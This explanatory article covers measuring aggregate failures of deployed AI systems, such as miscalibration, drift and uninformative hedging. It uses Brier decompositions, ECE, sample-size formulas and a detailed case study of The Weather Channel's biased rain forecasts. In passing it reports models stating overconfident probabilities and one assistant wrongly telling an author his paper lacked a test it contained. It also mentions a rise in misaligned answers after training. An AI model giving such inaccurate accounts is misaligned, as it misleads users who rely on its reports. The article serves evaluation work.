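# Detecting failures of deployed AI systems that show only across many outputs

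## Failures that show only in many outputs, and how to measure them

An aggregate failure of an AI system is a fault that exists in the statistics of many outputs although each output, taken alone, is acceptable. Suppose an assistant marks a hundred of its answers "90% sure" and 70 of them turn out to be right. No single answer gives the fault away. The right ones look well judged, and any one of the 30 wrong ones could be the miss in ten that "90%" allows for. Only the count shows that misses came three times as often as the stated confidence implies. (Seven right out of ten could still be bad luck, so the size of the sample matters a good deal.)

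Weather services have faced this problem for decades, because a dry day does not prove that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was wrong. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a panel under the World Meteorological Organization, notes that a single probability forecast is hard to verify, and that forecasters therefore verify sets of them against the outcomes. This is called forecast verification, and Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery credit meteorologists with much of its methodology.

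Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured a close counterpart to the opening example. Models from six companies answered questions about a folder of financial documents and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put all 123 of its answers in the range from 90 to 100, at an average of 98.5, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 put 97 answers in that range, at an average of 94.5, and 95% of those were right. Someone with only one of GPT-5.6-sol's answers could not see the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The sample is small, 41 questions asked three times each, and the grading program sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format ("$8.4M" for "$8.4 million"), so the true gap for GPT-5.6-sol may be somewhat narrower.

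### Miscalibration, drift and systematic hedging

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that things it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. A miscalibrated system can be overconfident, like the assistant above, or underconfident.

Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour, calibration or error rate. For example, answers marked "90% sure" might be right 90% of the time in March but only 80% of the time in June, and no single answer would reveal the change. Even a large sample from June won't reveal it without a comparable sample from March. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. All four became less well calibrated after deployment, although nobody had retrained the models or changed their thresholds. Calibration often worsened before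 any detectable decline in how well the systems ranked patients by risk. Language models can also drift because a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who ran ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Confidence can also shift within a single conversation. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell between the first and fifth turns, while that of two other models showed no significant change.

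Systematic hedging means either stating less confidence than the evidence supports or adding expressions of doubt that do not track error, across many outputs. The first fault is underconfidence, and a signed average shows it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best-scoring of the 15 models tested, stated confidence below its accuracy in all four categories of question. The second fault makes hedges uninformative, because "I may be wrong about this" is worth reading only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Even then it may not help much. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, but three quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge, and hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance.

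Aggregate failures don't always involve confidence. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that GPT-4o may give 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, though any single 7 is a valid answer. In a more serious case, described in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models fill in psychiatric questionnaires for 28,800 simulated patients. Among those with elevated depression scores, 97.3% satisfied a formal diagnostic rule on which symptoms must be present, so a clinician reviewing cases one at a time would find few problems. But average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a 24-point scale in every demographic group that Keough could compare with US survey data. More recent survey data reduced the gaps by about a point but did not eliminate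 any of them.

Rare errors are a different problem. An invented court citation may turn up once in ten thousand outputs, but whoever checks that output can see that it is false, and one instance proves the fault. Sánchez met such an error while drafting his paper with help from Fable 5, which told him, among other things, that the paper contained no test of long chains of look-ups. He checked the source documents and found that it did. A big sample helps to catch errors of this kind because they are rare. With an aggregate failure the sample itself is the evidence, and reading each output more carefully gains nothing. (The 30 wrong answers in the opening example are errors too, and a fact-checker could find each one. The fault at issue is the "90%".)

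Ordinary software monitoring is poorly suited to detecting these failures because it tracks error rates, response times and availability. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that these metrics show whether a response arrived but don't measure its quality or the distribution of responses. The paper classes 53% of verifiable public AI incidents as silent, a category that includes aggregate failures but also other problems, such as stale search results.

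### The joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes

Each case in a verification record pairs a stated probability f with an outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, built the modern approach on the joint distribution p(f, x), a table of the share of cases that fall on each combination of f and x. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, gives the example of forecasters who may use 13 different probabilities. With two possible outcomes, the table has 26 cells, but any 25 of the shares determine the last one because they must all add up to one.

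One can split the table in two ways:

p(f, x) = p(f) · p(x | f)  
p(f, x) = p(x) · p(f | x)

The upper line starts with the forecast and shows how often the forecaster used 0.9 and how often the event followed when they did. The lower line starts with the outcome and shows how often the event happened and what probabilities the forecaster had given before it happened.

Bias is the mean stated probability minus the mean outcome, and it is the crudest of the properties that one can read off. It can be zero while calibration is bad. Take an assistant that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, and that marks half its answers 0.9 and half 0.5. Its mean confidence is 0.7, its accuracy is 0.7, and neither number means what it appears to mean. Calibration requires the match at each stated value separately. (Meteorologists usually call it reliability.)

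Resolution is how much observed frequencies differ between cases given different probabilities. The assistant just described has no resolution, because its 0.9 answers are right as often as its 0.5 answers. Real models can come close to this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on guessing an author's age from a text. For five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the answer was wrong.

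Sharpness is how close the stated probabilities are to 0 and 1. It depends only on p(f), the distribution of those probabilities, and not on the outcomes, so a forecaster can increase it by stating more extreme probabilities. GPT-5.6-sol was extremely sharp in Sánchez's test, but all its answers fell into the top probability range, so the ranges could not be used to tell good answers from bad ones.

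Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days in some city, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated in the long run but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. The same is true of an assistant that is right 65% of the time and attaches "65% sure" to every answer. These constant forecasts state only the base rate, which meteorologists call climatology, and have no resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative.

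Statistical correction can always enforce reliability but cannot add resolution, as Zhu and Ebert explain. For example, a user who learns that a system's "90%" answers have been right 70% of the time can read "90%" as 70% from then on, without changing the system. Overconfidence in an AI system is therefore easier to correct than poor resolution, provided that it stays stable. If it drifts, the correction is no longer accurate.

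### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

BS = (1/n) Σ (fₖ − xₖ)²

Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, and a forecaster who gives 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three terms. Sort the n cases into groups by stated probability, so that group i has Nᵢ cases, a stated probability fᵢ and an observed frequency x̄ᵢ, and let x̄ be the overall frequency. Then:

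BS = (1/n) Σ Nᵢ (fᵢ − x̄ᵢ)² − (1/n) Σ Nᵢ (x̄ᵢ − x̄)² + x̄(1 − x̄)

The terms, from left to right, are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, a large reliability term means poor calibration. Resolution is subtracted, so more of it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is largest when the event happens half the time.

Take 100 answers, half stated at 0.9 and half at 0.6, of which 65 are right.

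| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.5 × 0² = 0 | 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125 |

Reliability is 0.02, resolution is 0.0025 and uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so the Brier score is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. Giving a confidence of 0.65 for every answer would have scored 0.2275, which is better. Taken at face value, the stated confidences were therefore less useful than a constant, although this is a demanding comparison because nobody knew the 0.65 in advance.

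The forecasts did contain some information, because replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and keeping 0.6 lowers the score to 0.225, slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.2275. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses such comparisons to explain the terms of the decomposition. Reliability is how much recalibration would lower the score (0.245 − 0.225 = 0.02), and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate (0.2275 − 0.225 = 0.0025).

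Better calibration does not always mean better forecasts. Brown compared two sets of forecasts of aircraft icing near large US cities, made 12 to 18 hours ahead and 1 to 8 hours ahead. The longer-range set was almost perfectly calibrated. The short-range set overstated the risk by 0.11 on average, and when the forecasters gave 50%, icing occurred only about a quarter of the time. Yet the short-range forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, mainly because they had more resolution and icing was a little less uncertain in their sample. The Brier skill score, 1 − BS/BS_ref, is the usual way to adjust for that difference in difficulty, and its reference is normally the base-rate forecast. The short-range forecasts were still ahead on this measure, with 0.24 against 0.17. The skill score in the worked example is −0.08.

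A recent AI case shows a similar mixture with far worse calibration. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for a hundred unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a stated probability for each. It solved 9 of the 87 usable problems, a rate of 0.103, while its mean stated probability was 0.617. Its Brier score was 0.351, well above (worse than) the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 0.5 for every problem. The ranking had some value, since in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. Murphy's formula, applied to the five probability bands in the paper, gives roughly 0.27 for reliability, 0.01 for resolution and 0.09 for uncertainty, so miscalibration accounts for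 most of the score. A mathematician could reasonably use the stated probabilities to decide which problems to try first, but would be badly misled by treating them as the actual chances of success. Because the model chose the problems itself and included only those it rated at 0.5 or more, the result doesn't show how well calibrated its lower probabilities are.

Brier scores from different test sets are not comparable, because the uncertainty term changes with the questions. On the four-choice questions used by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of their 15 models scored worse than this baseline.

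### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability for each group of forecasts. If calibration is perfect, all the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the stated probabilities were too high, and points above it mean that they were too low. The worked example has one point on the diagonal at (0.6, 0.6) and another well below it at (0.9, 0.7). A line through them is much flatter than the diagonal, and a flat curve indicates poor resolution. Forecasters usually add a small histogram of how often each probability occurred, which shows sharpness and which points rest on only a few cases. For example, in the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the band from 0.9 upwards held one problem.

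Machine-learning researchers more often report a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort cases into bins by stated probability, take the absolute gap between mean stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (Nᵢ/n) |f̄ᵢ − x̄ᵢ|

The worked example has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The measure is easy to read but has three weaknesses. It doesn't show the direction of the error, which is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report the signed gap. It also depends on the choice of bins. The assistant that is right 70% of the time and alternates between 0.9 and 0.5 has an ECE of 0.2 with narrow bins, but zero if one wide bin holds both values. Finally, ECE should never be used alone because a constant forecast of the base rate gets a perfect score.

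### Why some scores reward honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has probability p of being right and states q instead. The expected Brier score for that answer is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when q = p, so both exaggeration and excessive caution worsen the expected score. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 0.9 gives 0.25, and stating 1 gives 0.30.

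A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, point out that the absolute difference |x − q| is not proper. With p = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a falsely certain forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.30. Training or selecting a system on that score therefore rewards overconfidence. Right-or-wrong marking has a related defect, because a guess can earn a point and "I don't know" cannot. Hu and colleagues count this among the root causes of overconfident models.

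ECE is not a proper score either, meaning one that removes the incentive to misreport. A forecaster who believes some answers to be 90% likely and others 40% can reach a perfect ECE in the long run by stating the average for all of them. Lai and colleagues cite DeGroot and Fienberg's older warning that well-calibrated forecasts need not be the forecaster's honest opinions. Whether a language model's stated percentage reflects any inner estimate is a separate question, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues allow that it may partly reflect how the prompt was worded.

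### What weather services have and AI operators often lack

All of these measures need a stated probability, a defined event, an outcome that is known quickly and a steady stream of comparable cases. Rain forecasts meet all four requirements because each gives a percentage chance of rain at a given place between given hours, the outcome is known soon after the period ends, and the next forecast is of the same kind. Outsiders could therefore check The Weather Channel's rain forecasts and find a bias in them.

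Most AI answers come without a stated probability of being correct. Hu and colleagues explain that free text has no natural one, because many different strings can express the same answer and training distorts the probabilities that a model assigns to individual words. An operator can ask the model for a probability, or sample it repeatedly and see how often its answers agree, but the two methods measure slightly different things.

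The event is often vague as well. Whether advice was good, for example, is much harder to score than whether a mathematical conjecture is true. Even with explicit conjectures, Khaitan and colleagues had to drop five of the hundred because the problem as written was flawed or had no definite true-or-false reading. Eight more had been settled before the model gave its probabilities.

Data on outcomes may arrive late or never. In the hospitals Kopanitsa describes, slow documentation delayed the checks that relied on patient outcomes, and missing or late input data gave earlier warning of problems. A chatbot operator usually has less outcome data, because users who act on a wrong answer seldom come back to report it.

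Outputs from a deployed AI system are also hard to compare, because its traffic mixes legal questions with recipes and debugging, and the mix changes from week to week. The working group's guide recommends pooling many cases to get stable statistics, but warns that pooling can hide differences between them. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely deployed on-device model, found that the model confidently made things up on tasks that called for caution and needlessly refused tasks that did not. Opposite faults like these can partly cancel out in a pooled average, so an operator has to split the record by task, which leaves fewer cases in each group.

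## The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

The Weather Channel, a US cable network, also publishes ten-day forecasts on its website, with a chance of rain for each day. The company did not archive them, so anyone who wanted to check the percentages had to record them as they appeared. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded 169,163 forecasts at 42 locations over 14 months.

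### Matching forecasts to rain gauges

Bickel and Kim began with a major city in each of the 50 states. From 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006, a spreadsheet macro copied the forecast for one postal code in each city at 11:30 a.m. Central time. Each forecast covered ten lead times, from 0 days (the same day) to 9 days. To determine whether it had rained, they used a federal archive of hourly records from the nearest weather station and counted 0.01 inch or more of precipitation, including snow, as rain.

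A distant gauge may stay dry while it rains in the city, so Bickel and Kim dropped eight cities whose station was more than 20 km away. In the remaining 42, the average distance was about 7 km. They also had to match the hours, because the published percentage covered 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time, and in the eastern states that period had already begun when the macro ran. For same-day forecasts, they left out any rain that fell before the forecast time, so they counted rain on only 18% of those occasions, compared with 21% at the other lead times.

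### Testing the 20% forecasts

The average same-day forecast gave a 23.2% chance of rain, and rain followed 18.0% of the time. Meteorologists call it a wet bias when the stated chances of rain are higher than how often it rains. The Weather Channel gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and rain followed on about 270 of them (5.5%), whereas calibrated forecasts would have been followed by rain 986 times. Although none of these 20% forecasts looked wrong on its own, together they account for nearly four fifths of the net excess of forecast over observed rain.

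To decide whether a gap like this could be chance, Bickel and Kim drew an interval around the diagonal of the reliability diagram. If the true probability is f and there are N forecasts, the observed frequency should fall, 99% of the time, within

f ± 2.576 √( f(1 − f) / N )

With f = 0.2 and N = 4,930, the standard error is 0.0057 and the margin is 0.0147. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would have rained after about 18.5% to 21.5% of them. The observed 5.5% is about 25 standard errors below 20%.

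The formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, but they are correlated because one storm can bring rain to several cities and last for days. Correlated forecasts carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so the true interval is wider. This hardly matters here, because even if the 4,930 forecasts carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, 5.5% would still lie at the edge of the interval.

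Same-day forecasts of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100% failed the test, and those from 40% to 90% passed. Some of the groups that passed were small, which makes their results weaker evidence. There were only 234 forecasts of 70%, for example, so the margin is almost 8 percentage points either way and a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. At 0% and 100% the margin is zero, so a single rainy day at 0% or dry day at 100% is enough to fail. Bickel and Kim suggested that the company stop using those two values and publish forecasts in steps of 5%, from 5% to 95%.

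They also excluded any probability that the company had issued fewer than 40 times at a given lead time. The formula relies on the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which they considered very good when Nf(1 − f) is above 10. That requires more than 40 forecasts at f = 0.5 but at least 112 at f = 0.9, so a flat cutoff of 40 is lenient near the ends of the scale. The cutoff made little difference to the full-year results. It removed 154 of 169,163 forecasts, and every remaining group between 10% and 90% also met the stricter requirement, though the 113 two-day forecasts of 90% only just did.

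The Brier score would have been a poor way to find this fault. The same-day score was 0.095, and replacing every "20%" with 5.5% would have lowered it only to about 0.089. Squaring shrinks the 0.145 gap between those two probabilities, and the low forecasts separated dry days from wet ones quite well.

### Splitting by lead time and season

The average forecast for all ten lead times combined was less than 3 percentage points too high. Bickel and Kim instead analysed each lead time separately and gave each a skill score relative to the base rate.

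| Lead time (days) | Mean forecast | Frequency of rain | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.232 | 0.180 | 35.9% |
| 3 | 0.242 | 0.211 | 16.1% |
| 6 | 0.231 | 0.212 | 5.4% |
| 7 | 0.198 | 0.212 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 0.265 | 0.213 | −12.0% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 0.209 | −8.2% |

The same-day and eight-day forecasts had the same average bias, 0.052. The same-day forecasts were still useful, but at eight days a reader would have done better to ignore the forecast and assume the usual 21% chance of rain.

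Forecasts must lose skill at longer lead times because the weather becomes harder to predict, but they can stay calibrated if they move closer to the base rate. The Weather Channel's longest-range forecasts moved away from it instead. At eight days, its most common forecasts were 60%, given 4,082 times, and 0%, given 3,395 times. At nine days, rain followed between 12% and 32% of the time whatever the forecast, so Bickel and Kim concluded that calibrated forecasts would have had to stay within that range.

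The company's working routine explains part of this. Its meteorologists rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, so the figures for days 7 to 9 were essentially raw computer output. Bickel and Kim inferred that human editing added considerable skill to the forecasts for nearer days, which is plausible, but they had no unedited forecasts for those days to compare. The drop in human editing after day 6 also doesn't by itself explain the surge in 60% forecasts, which came at day 8, not day 7.

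The same-day forecasts also overstated the chance of rain more in the warm season. From April to September they averaged 0.262 against a rain frequency of 0.176, a bias of 0.086, compared with 0.029 in the cooler months. The company forecast higher chances of rain in the warm season even though it rained slightly less often, and its skill score was about half as large (22.5% against 44.3%). The record included only one summer, which is too little data to tell whether this was a lasting pattern.

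### Almost 13 million forecasts

Eric Floehr, the founder of the forecast-monitoring company ForecastWatch, joined the two researchers for a much larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011). They gathered 12.8 million probability of precipitation (PoP) forecasts for 734 stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The forecasts came from The Weather Channel, the commercial provider CustomWeather and the National Weather Service (NWS), the government agency whose forecasts are free to anyone in the US. The researchers also checked the outcomes, discarding a station's record for a day if its hourly rainfall and its daily total differed by more than 0.1 inch.

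The National Weather Service (NWS) forecasts were harder to beat than the base rate. In the cool season, the one-day skill scores were 0.469 for the NWS and 0.420 for The Weather Channel, and in the warm season they were 0.358 and 0.330. The two services' forecast periods covered different hours in the western states, so the comparison was not quite even. In the Northeast, where the hours matched, the NWS did better at all three lead times in both seasons. Bickel and colleagues concluded that in most cases The Weather Channel added no skill to the NWS forecasts, which it could have used for free. CustomWeather's forecasts covered 24 hours instead of 12, which raised the frequency of rain from about 22% to 31%, so the researchers used skill scores instead of Brier scores to compare it with the others.

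A larger sample also makes the interval narrower. With 25,000 forecasts of 20%, the margin shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to about 0.65. By this standard most NWS forecasts failed too, although the service had a reputation for good calibration. Many of the gaps were small, and some probably came from rounding. A forecast of "40%" seemed to stand for anything from 40% to 50%, and adding 5 points to the middle values would have brought them closer to the diagonal. At this sample size, forecasts can fail the test because of a gap too small to matter to users, so one has to look at the size of the gap. The narrower intervals also depend more heavily on the assumption of independence. The researchers acknowledged that this assumption was certainly false, but they did not know how strong the dependence was and did not correct for it.

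CustomWeather stated its forecasts to the nearest percentage point, and the second study's larger sample was big enough to test whether that precision was real. In most cases it was, since rain was more frequent after a forecast of, say, 31% than after one of 30%. The first study was too small to test this. It had about 17,000 forecasts per lead time, and spreading them over 101 possible values would have left about 170 for each, with a margin of error of 9 points around 30%. Even in the second study, the margin was nearly 2 points for a typical value, so the evidence is the steady rise in rain frequency across the whole scale, not any single one-point difference.

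The Weather Channel's average bias had changed by then. One-day forecasts in the warm season were only 0.006 too high, against 0.064 in the first study, while the cool-season bias had grown from 0.014 to 0.032. Some of the difference may come from the new set of stations and from a later collection time, which shortened the lead. The small average was also partly due to errors cancelling out. When the company forecast a 70% chance of rain a day ahead, it rained 84% of the time. In an interim paper on the first of the two years, Bickel and colleagues found that one-day forecasts of 20% and below were still significantly miscalibrated and did worse than the base rate.

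### An editing tool or a commercial motive

Outcomes can show that it rained about 5% of the time when the forecast was 20%, but not why, so Bickel and Kim asked The Weather Channel. Their explanation is based on correspondence in December 2007 with Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the company, according to a footnote in the conference version of their paper.

Rose explained that forecasters set the chance of rain indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then worked out the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as a dry forecast. Bickel and Kim suspected that the program therefore treated all dry values as nearly equivalent and would not lower a 20% chance to 5%. This might also explain why the company gave a 10% chance only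 half as often as a 20% chance in its same-day forecasts.

Another part of the procedure should have had the opposite effect and lowered the forecasts. The daytime figure was the highest of the hourly chances of rain, and the chance of rain at some point in twelve hours is at least as high as the chance in any one of them. If the hourly figures had been accurate, the daytime figure would have been correct or too low.

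The statistician Nate Silver gave a different explanation in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. In a passage that a reader posted on Econlib (2014), Silver wrote that the company deliberately exaggerated small chances of rain and was willing to admit it. People are angry when rain spoils a picnic after a dry forecast, but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Rose, who was also Silver's source, told him that with "zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble". ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019), a company post about Floehr's contribution to the book, also describes the wet bias as deliberate. A survey of weather-app users, *That's not what my app says*, gives some support to this motive. Most respondents did not regard a rain forecast as wrong if they stayed dry but it rained nearby, so a false alarm does a forecaster little harm.

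Cook (2012), in *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy*, summarises Silver's point as forecasters "reporting 20% when they predict 5%". The verification data cannot confirm that anyone predicted 5%, because software that produced 20% by accident would leave the same record. The summer peak fits both explanations, since summer brings isolated thunderstorms and more outdoor plans. Both could also be partly true, because a company has little reason to fix an accidental error that spares it complaints. Rose's remark to Silver is good evidence that the company welcomed the bias, but weaker evidence that it introduced the bias on purpose.

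There is better evidence that The Weather Channel intended the shortage of 50% forecasts. It gave 50% only 95 times at eight days ahead, although 60% was its most frequent forecast at that range. The 2011 study reports that the company deliberately avoided 50% because it believed users would take it as an admission of ignorance. A 50% forecast is in fact a strong statement, because it is more than twice the usual frequency of rain. Silver wrote that commercial forecasters would flip a coin to move such forecasts to 40% or 60%. A fair coin would move about as many forecasts to 40% as to 60%, so coin flips alone cannot explain why 60% was more than three times as common as 40% at eight days.

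CustomWeather's forecasts were nearly useless for seven or more days ahead. When the researchers asked about this, the company's founder, Geoff Flint, replied that the data for those days contained no usable rain probabilities. The company had been deriving the probabilities from predicted rainfall totals, and Flint agreed that this method needed improvement.

The Weather Channel replaced its forecasters' editing software in July 2014, as Rose, Eck and colleagues (2015) describe in *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)*. The change could have shown how much of the wet bias the old software caused. That software had been used for about 12 years, so it was presumably in use during both studies. With the new software, forecasters set limits on the computer's output instead of rewriting it, and some found it hard to give up control of the rain probabilities. Rain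 forecasts improved over the following year. But the company had replaced its core forecasting system as part of the same overhaul, and Rose and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to that, so the effect of the editing software remains unknown. ForecastWatch's *NEW REPORT* (2025) compared 15 providers' forecasts for 2024. It ranked The Weather Channel second worldwide for overall accuracy and Microsoft first for rain probabilities, but gave no calibration figures for either.

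## How many observations a check needs

The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts were so far off that a much smaller sample than Bickel and Kim's would have shown the error. Operators of AI systems often look for subtler faults using far fewer graded answers. If a system marks ten answers "90% sure" and only seven are right, that is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated system would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

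### Testing one stated probability

Suppose a system assigns each of n answers a probability p₀ of being right, but the true probability is p₁. If the system were calibrated, the observed frequency of right answers would vary around p₀ with a standard error of √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). A check with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm when the observed frequency is more than 1.96 of these standard errors from p₀.

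The power of the check is the probability that it detects a fault of a given size. For 80% power, four in five samples from the faulty system must fall beyond the alarm line, which means that the line must lie 0.84 standard errors from p₁. For an overconfident system, the two conditions meet where

p₀ − 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = p₁ + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

and solving for n gives

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

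With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, this is 0.925²/0.1², or about 86 outcomes.

| Stated probability | True rate 10 points lower | 5 points lower | 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 53 | 185 | 1,031 |
| 90% | 86 | 316 | 1,856 |
| 80% | 137 | 528 | 3,208 |
| 70% | 172 | 676 | 4,166 |
| 50% | 194 | 783 | 4,904 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample. The smallest entries are approximate because the formula assumes that the number of right answers is normally distributed. For example, with 86 answers marked 90%, the alarm goes off if 71 or fewer are right, and the exact power is about 76%.

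The table gives the number of answers needed at one stated probability, so checking a system that states many different probabilities takes that many answers at each one. Fable 5 looked well calibrated on 97 answers in Sánchez's test, but the table shows that a sample of that size would often miss a gap of five points.

An operator who worries only about overconfidence can use a one-sided check. Valentin (2026) recommends this in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* for systems such as robots and medical monitors, where excessive caution does little harm. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 1.645, and telling 80% from 90% takes 69 outcomes instead of 86. However, a one-sided check can never find systematic hedging. Valentin also suggests fixing a tolerance in advance, so that a system does not fail over a trivial gap when the sample is very large, as happened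 to most of the National Weather Service's forecasts.

### Comparing two periods

A calibration check has a known target, because the system itself stated it. Drift has no such target. Someone who wants to know whether accuracy fell between March and June has to estimate both rates, and if these are p₁ and p₂, the number of outcomes needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

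Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 197 outcomes in each period, while a fall to 85% takes 683 and a fall to 88% takes 3,839. A long earlier record reduces the number of new outcomes needed. With 1,000 graded answers from March, about 136 from June are enough to detect a fall to 80%.

Asking the same questions in both periods also helps. Some questions are hard in March and still hard in June, and their difficulty cancels out when one looks at the change in each question's score. This is called pairing, and it reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting the fall from 90% to 80% takes 103 questions instead of 197. (In that case, 12% of the questions go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right.)

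Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the same calculation for comparing two models. In his example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions with pairing, which means comparing the two models' scores on each question. By the same formula, it would take about 1,454 without pairing. Miller also allows for models that answer the same question differently on different attempts. With 198 questions, asking each model every question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeats average out the randomness in a model's answers but not the differences between questions, so beyond some point only new questions help.

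*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares more than two models using repeated-measures analysis of variance, which gives the same result as Miller's paired test when there are only two. The method would also suit a fixed set of questions that an operator runs every week. Pairing needs such a set because live traffic seldom repeats itself, but the set can't reveal a change in kinds of request that it leaves out.

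### Rare faults

A fault may be so rare that a sample contains no instance of it. If it occurs with probability p in each output, then n independent outputs are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a check finds no failures in n outputs, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 outputs with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that a system invents court citations in fewer than one output in 10,000 would require checking about 30,000 outputs and finding no invented citations. The rule also applies to claims of certainty. If a system marks 60 answers "100% sure" and all 60 are right, up to 5% of such answers could still be wrong.

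Comparing two low rates takes even larger samples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. By the two-period formula, detecting this change reliably takes about 4,050 independent answers from each version of the model, even though the rate more than doubles.

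### Why calibration error misleads in small samples

Expected calibration error (ECE) is too high on average in small samples, even for a perfectly calibrated system. In each bin, the observed frequency differs slightly from the stated probability by chance. ECE averages the absolute values of these gaps, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel out.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 500 answers with stated probabilities near 0.8, and an analyst sorts them into ten bins of 50. The observed frequency in each bin has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057. A normal variable deviates from its mean by √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard errors on average, so the expected ECE is 0.80 × 0.057 = 0.045. A reader could mistake that for overconfidence of four or five points. Reducing the expected ECE to 0.0045 would take about 50,000 answers.

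Real overconfidence is also hard to detect with ECE. If the system overstated every probability by five points, its ECE would average about 0.062, and a perfect system's ECE varies by about 0.011 from sample to sample, so the two systems would often be hard to tell apart. The signed average gap works much better. Its standard error over all 500 answers is 0.018, so a five-point gap is 2.8 standard errors from zero. However, overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. ECE values from samples of different sizes are not comparable unless the analyst corrects for the bias.

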